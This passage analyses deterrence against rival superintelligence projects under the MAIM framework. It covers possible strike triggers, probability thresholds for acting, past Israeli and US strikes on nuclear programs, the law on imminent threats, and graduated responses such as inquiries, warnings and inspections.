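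Delaney, in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, puts rough numbers on a similar chain of claims. He gives a 70 percent chance that China would expect American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless. If so, he gives a 60 percent chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack, and if that happened, a 60 percent chance that Washington would back down. The combined probability is about 25 percent. These are one person's judgments, but they illustrate how a chain of claims can be unlikely to hold as a whole even when each step is more likely than not.

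### What could serve as a trigger

Hendrycks and Khoja agree with their critics that "AGI" is too vague to serve as a red line that would bring a response if crossed. Evidence of a crash program for AGI would therefore not be enough even for them. Their preferred trigger is a huge number of AI systems designing the next generation of AI with no people involved. When a Lawfare interviewer suggested that superhuman ability in hacking or biological weapons alone would trigger MAIM, Hendrycks answered that it would depend.

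The ratings below are judgments about how well outsiders could use each possible trigger.

| Possible trigger | Visibility | Clarity | Lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cluster above a fixed size | Good for one large site, poor if split | High, if both sides accept the number | One to several years |
| One user controls most of a country's training chips | Poor | Medium | Months to years |
| A secret project merges rival labs | Poor without insiders | Medium | Months to years |
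| New data centers hardened against attack | Medium | Low | Months to years |
| A model outperforms experts at a dangerous task | Poor before release | Medium, if both sides accept a test | Possibly none |
| Fully automated AI research | Poor | Low | Disputed: days to years |

A large cluster is the easiest of these signs to see, but its size alone is a bad trigger for an attack. American companies already have sites of about a gigawatt, so a limit at that level would give Beijing grounds to attack companies that sell chatbots. Better training methods might let an American lab build superintelligence while staying under a limit of ten gigawatts.

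Automated research has the opposite weakness, because it is much closer to what people fear but develops gradually. Suppose AI systems do 30 percent of a lab's research in January, 60 percent in June and 90 percent in December. Even the lab's managers might disagree about when people stopped being in charge, and a foreign analyst would know far less. MIRI's essay compares this to "salami slicing", in which an aggressor advances in steps too small to justify a response.

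Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can work without a precise limit. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said exactly how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the limit. This is a fair point about vague threats, but a national blackout would be obvious to everyone, whereas two governments could disagree for months about whether an AI lab had automated its research.

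MIRI's essay proposes setting the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centers. Monitoring would be easier, and analysts would not have to work out what a cluster was for, because any cluster above the limit would count as a violation. But the two countries would have to restrict their own commercial AI and give up some of its benefits.

Several signs together would be better evidence than any one alone. For example, analysts might find that a single command controls most of a country's training chips, that its leading lab has stopped releasing models, and that AI agents there run experiments without human approval. Evidence of the last sign would probably have to come from someone inside the lab.

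### How sure leaders would need to be

Leaders can make the choice clearer by putting costs on both kinds of mistake. Let F be the cost of acting against a program that does not exist, M the cost of failing to act against a real one, and p the probability that the program is real. Assume for now that action always works and has no other costs. Acting then costs (1 − p) × F on average, while doing nothing costs p × M. Acting is better when:

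p > F ÷ (F + M)

If M is four times F, the threshold is 20 percent.

In practice, an attack might fail. It could also start a war, whether or not the program was real. Let s be the chance that the attack works, and W the probability of war multiplied by its cost. The threshold becomes:

p > (F + W) ÷ (F + s × M)

The examples below are invented, with F set at 1.

| Cost of inaction (M) | Chance the attack works (s) | Risk of war | Probability needed |
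|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | None | 20% |
| 4 | 50% | None | 33% |
| 4 | 50% | 10% chance of a war costing 10 | 67% |
| 4 | 50% | 20% chance of a war costing 10 | 100% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% chance of a war costing 10 | 6% |
| 100 | 50% | 20% chance of a war costing 1,000 | Never worth acting |

A warning that meets the simple 20 percent threshold can still be far too weak to justify an attack that is likely to fail or start a war. In the earlier indicator-list example, about 32 percent of alarms were true, which would justify acting in the first row but not in the second.

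The last two rows differ only in how bad a war would be. Two ministers could agree about every satellite image and still disagree about whether to attack, because one is more afraid of permanent foreign domination and the other of nuclear war. According to Delaney, reasonable people also dispute how likely humans are to keep control of superintelligence and how valuable a future shared with China would be. More intelligence about Chinese data centers would not settle these disagreements.

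*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that in a series of RAND exercises for US policymakers, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to the first country to build it wanted a more aggressive response. Carrying out that response would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures, during which someone might have questioned the evidence.

The war term is hard to estimate because it depends on relations at the time. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that an AI race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if AI projects became well protected against cyberattacks and other sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on threats of missile attack, which the paper considers dangerously unstable.

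Leaders also have to ask what p refers to. Suppose, for illustration, that analysts are 80 percent sure a crash program exists. If it does, they think there is a 30 percent chance that it is close to superintelligence, and if it is close, a 50 percent chance that the rival would use superintelligence to dominate others. The probability that all three are true is 12 percent. A minister who heard only the 80 percent figure would think the case for an attack was much stronger than it was. A rival could also lose control of its system without meaning to dominate anyone, so analysts should estimate that danger separately.

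Finally, the formula compares acting now only with never acting. If waiting a month would do little harm and might bring better evidence, leaders should want a higher probability before they act today. The argument for waiting is much weaker if the last chance to act is about to pass.

### What persuaded leaders to strike before

On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft bombed Osirak, a reactor that France was building for Iraq near Baghdad. The reactor's existence was public knowledge, and Iraq had accepted international inspections. Israel had no proof that Iraq would use it to make a bomb. The heads of Israel's foreign and military intelligence services both opposed the attack. Prime Minister Menachem Begin went ahead largely because bombing the reactor after it had started up could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

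Iraq then put far more money and people into secret uranium enrichment, and by 1990 American analysts had badly underestimated the result. Historians still disagree about whether the attack delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Saddam Hussein try harder to get one. In the formula above, an attack can destroy its target and still not "work", because the rival may rebuild in secret.

In 2007 Israel and the United States had much the same evidence about Syria's reactor at Al Kibar but reached different decisions. President Bush told Prime Minister Ehud Olmert in July that he could not justify bombing it, because his intelligence agencies had not confirmed a weapons program. He preferred to expose the reactor and put diplomatic pressure on Syria, with force in reserve. Olmert considered a secret reactor of that kind in a hostile neighboring country reason enough to attack. Israel had more to lose if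 the reactor produced a bomb, so its threshold was lower. It bombed the reactor in September, before it had started operating, and kept quiet about the strike for more than ten years, which made it easier for Syria not to retaliate.

In June 2025 there was strong evidence that Iran had the capability to build a nuclear weapon, but weak evidence that it intended to. International inspectors had measured more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which is close to weapons grade. But in March the US director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, had told Congress that Iran was not building a weapon and that its supreme leader had not authorized one. Israel claimed to have newer evidence of work on a weapon and attacked on 13 June. The United States bombed three nuclear sites on 22 June, after Trump said Gabbard was wrong. Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base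 in Qatar before a ceasefire on 24 June. Afterward the inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was.

Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear program by force. The comparison supports them on one point, since the attackers in all three cases acted on capability, hostility and a fear that time was running out, without waiting for proof that the other side had decided to build a bomb.

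Past attacks on nuclear programs in Iraq, Syria and Iran are a poor guide to how an attack on an American or Chinese AI project would go. None of the three countries had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Their reactors and enrichment plants also had few plausible uses, and Israel could argue that it had to bomb the Iraqi and Syrian reactors before they started up. A data center has no comparable deadline, and its owner could move a model to another site.

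### When a threat is imminent in law

The UN Charter bans the use of force between states but preserves the right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Some lawyers take those words literally. Many others also accept force against an imminent attack. They usually start from an incident in 1837, when British forces entered American territory and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamboat supplying rebels in Canada. The US secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that self-defense required a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

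The United States, Britain and some other governments now judge imminence by more than how soon an attack would come. They also consider how likely and how serious it would be, and whether the victim would have another chance to prevent it. Any use of force must also be necessary and proportionate.

Even the broad reading requires a threatened armed attack. Training a model is not an armed attack, so a crash program would not meet the test, however advanced it was. Analysts would need evidence that the rival planned to use the system in an attack, such as orders to disable another country's nuclear forces. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that pursuing total dominance through superintelligence can be considered an act of war, and expect international norms to adapt as governments understand the danger. Their argument is about what the rules should become, and current law does not reflect it.

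Past strikes on nuclear sites offer limited legal support for attacking a rival's AGI program. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned Israel's 1981 attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor. Few governments criticized Israel's 2007 attack on Syria's Al Kibar reactor, but Israel had not publicly defended it as lawful. Israel and the United States both claimed self-defense when they struck Iran's nuclear sites in 2025, and many international lawyers disagreed.

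Even covert sabotage can count as a use of force if it destroys equipment. A bombing would also raise questions under the laws of war, because a commercial data center may serve hospitals and banks as well as a secret project.

### Responses that need less certainty

A government has options between doing nothing and attacking. These milder responses do less harm if the warning is wrong, so leaders can use them much earlier.

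| Response | What the warning should show | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the rival for an explanation | One unexplained indication | Reveals what the asker can see |
| Protect labs, power grids and military systems | A small but real chance of a program | The rival may read it as secrecy |
| Warn the rival privately | Several independent indications, with most innocent explanations ruled out | The program may hide better |
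| Demand inspections or impose economic penalties | A probable program, with evidence allies can examine | Loss of credibility if wrong |
| Sabotage | State command, dangerous progress and the right target | Retaliation; only a short delay |
| Open attack | All of that, an imminent armed attack, and no other way to stop it | War between nuclear powers |

The same formula applies to asking about a suspected program. Suppose an unnecessary inquiry does 0.02 units of harm, compared with 1 for a mistaken attack, and asking about a real program would prevent a tenth of a loss of 4, or 0.4. The threshold for asking is then 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.4), or about 5 percent. An analyst who already put the chance of a crash program at 5 percent could justify asking after almost any new sign.

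Protective measures are easier still to justify, because many are useful even if the rival has no crash program. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making the American AI industry more resilient and preparing to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They describe this as a way to avoid disaster however the race turns out, and it does not require analysts to know who is ahead. Mazarr proposes a similar plan but adds a formal promise by each country not to attack the other's AI programs. He admits there is too little trust for promises alone to work.

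In a private warning, a government should name the behavior that worries it and what would resolve the concern. The rival can only deny a charge as vague as "We know about your AGI program," but it may be able to give a reassuring answer to "You have moved three companies' chips to one site, and we would like to know who controls them." A government that can't point to anything so specific probably isn't ready to threaten anyone.

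Hendrycks and his co-authors think the threat of sabotage would give states the leverage to demand inspections, so they wouldn't have to rely on spying alone. MIRI's essay objects that this is circular, because a state must know that its rival has crossed a line before it can credibly threaten to respond, and it may need inspectors to find that out. Hendrycks and Khoja expect states to begin with what their own spies can see and add inspections later. That could work for large, known data centers, where both sides already have some information. It would help much less with a secret project, because a state can't demand to inspect a site it hasn't found.
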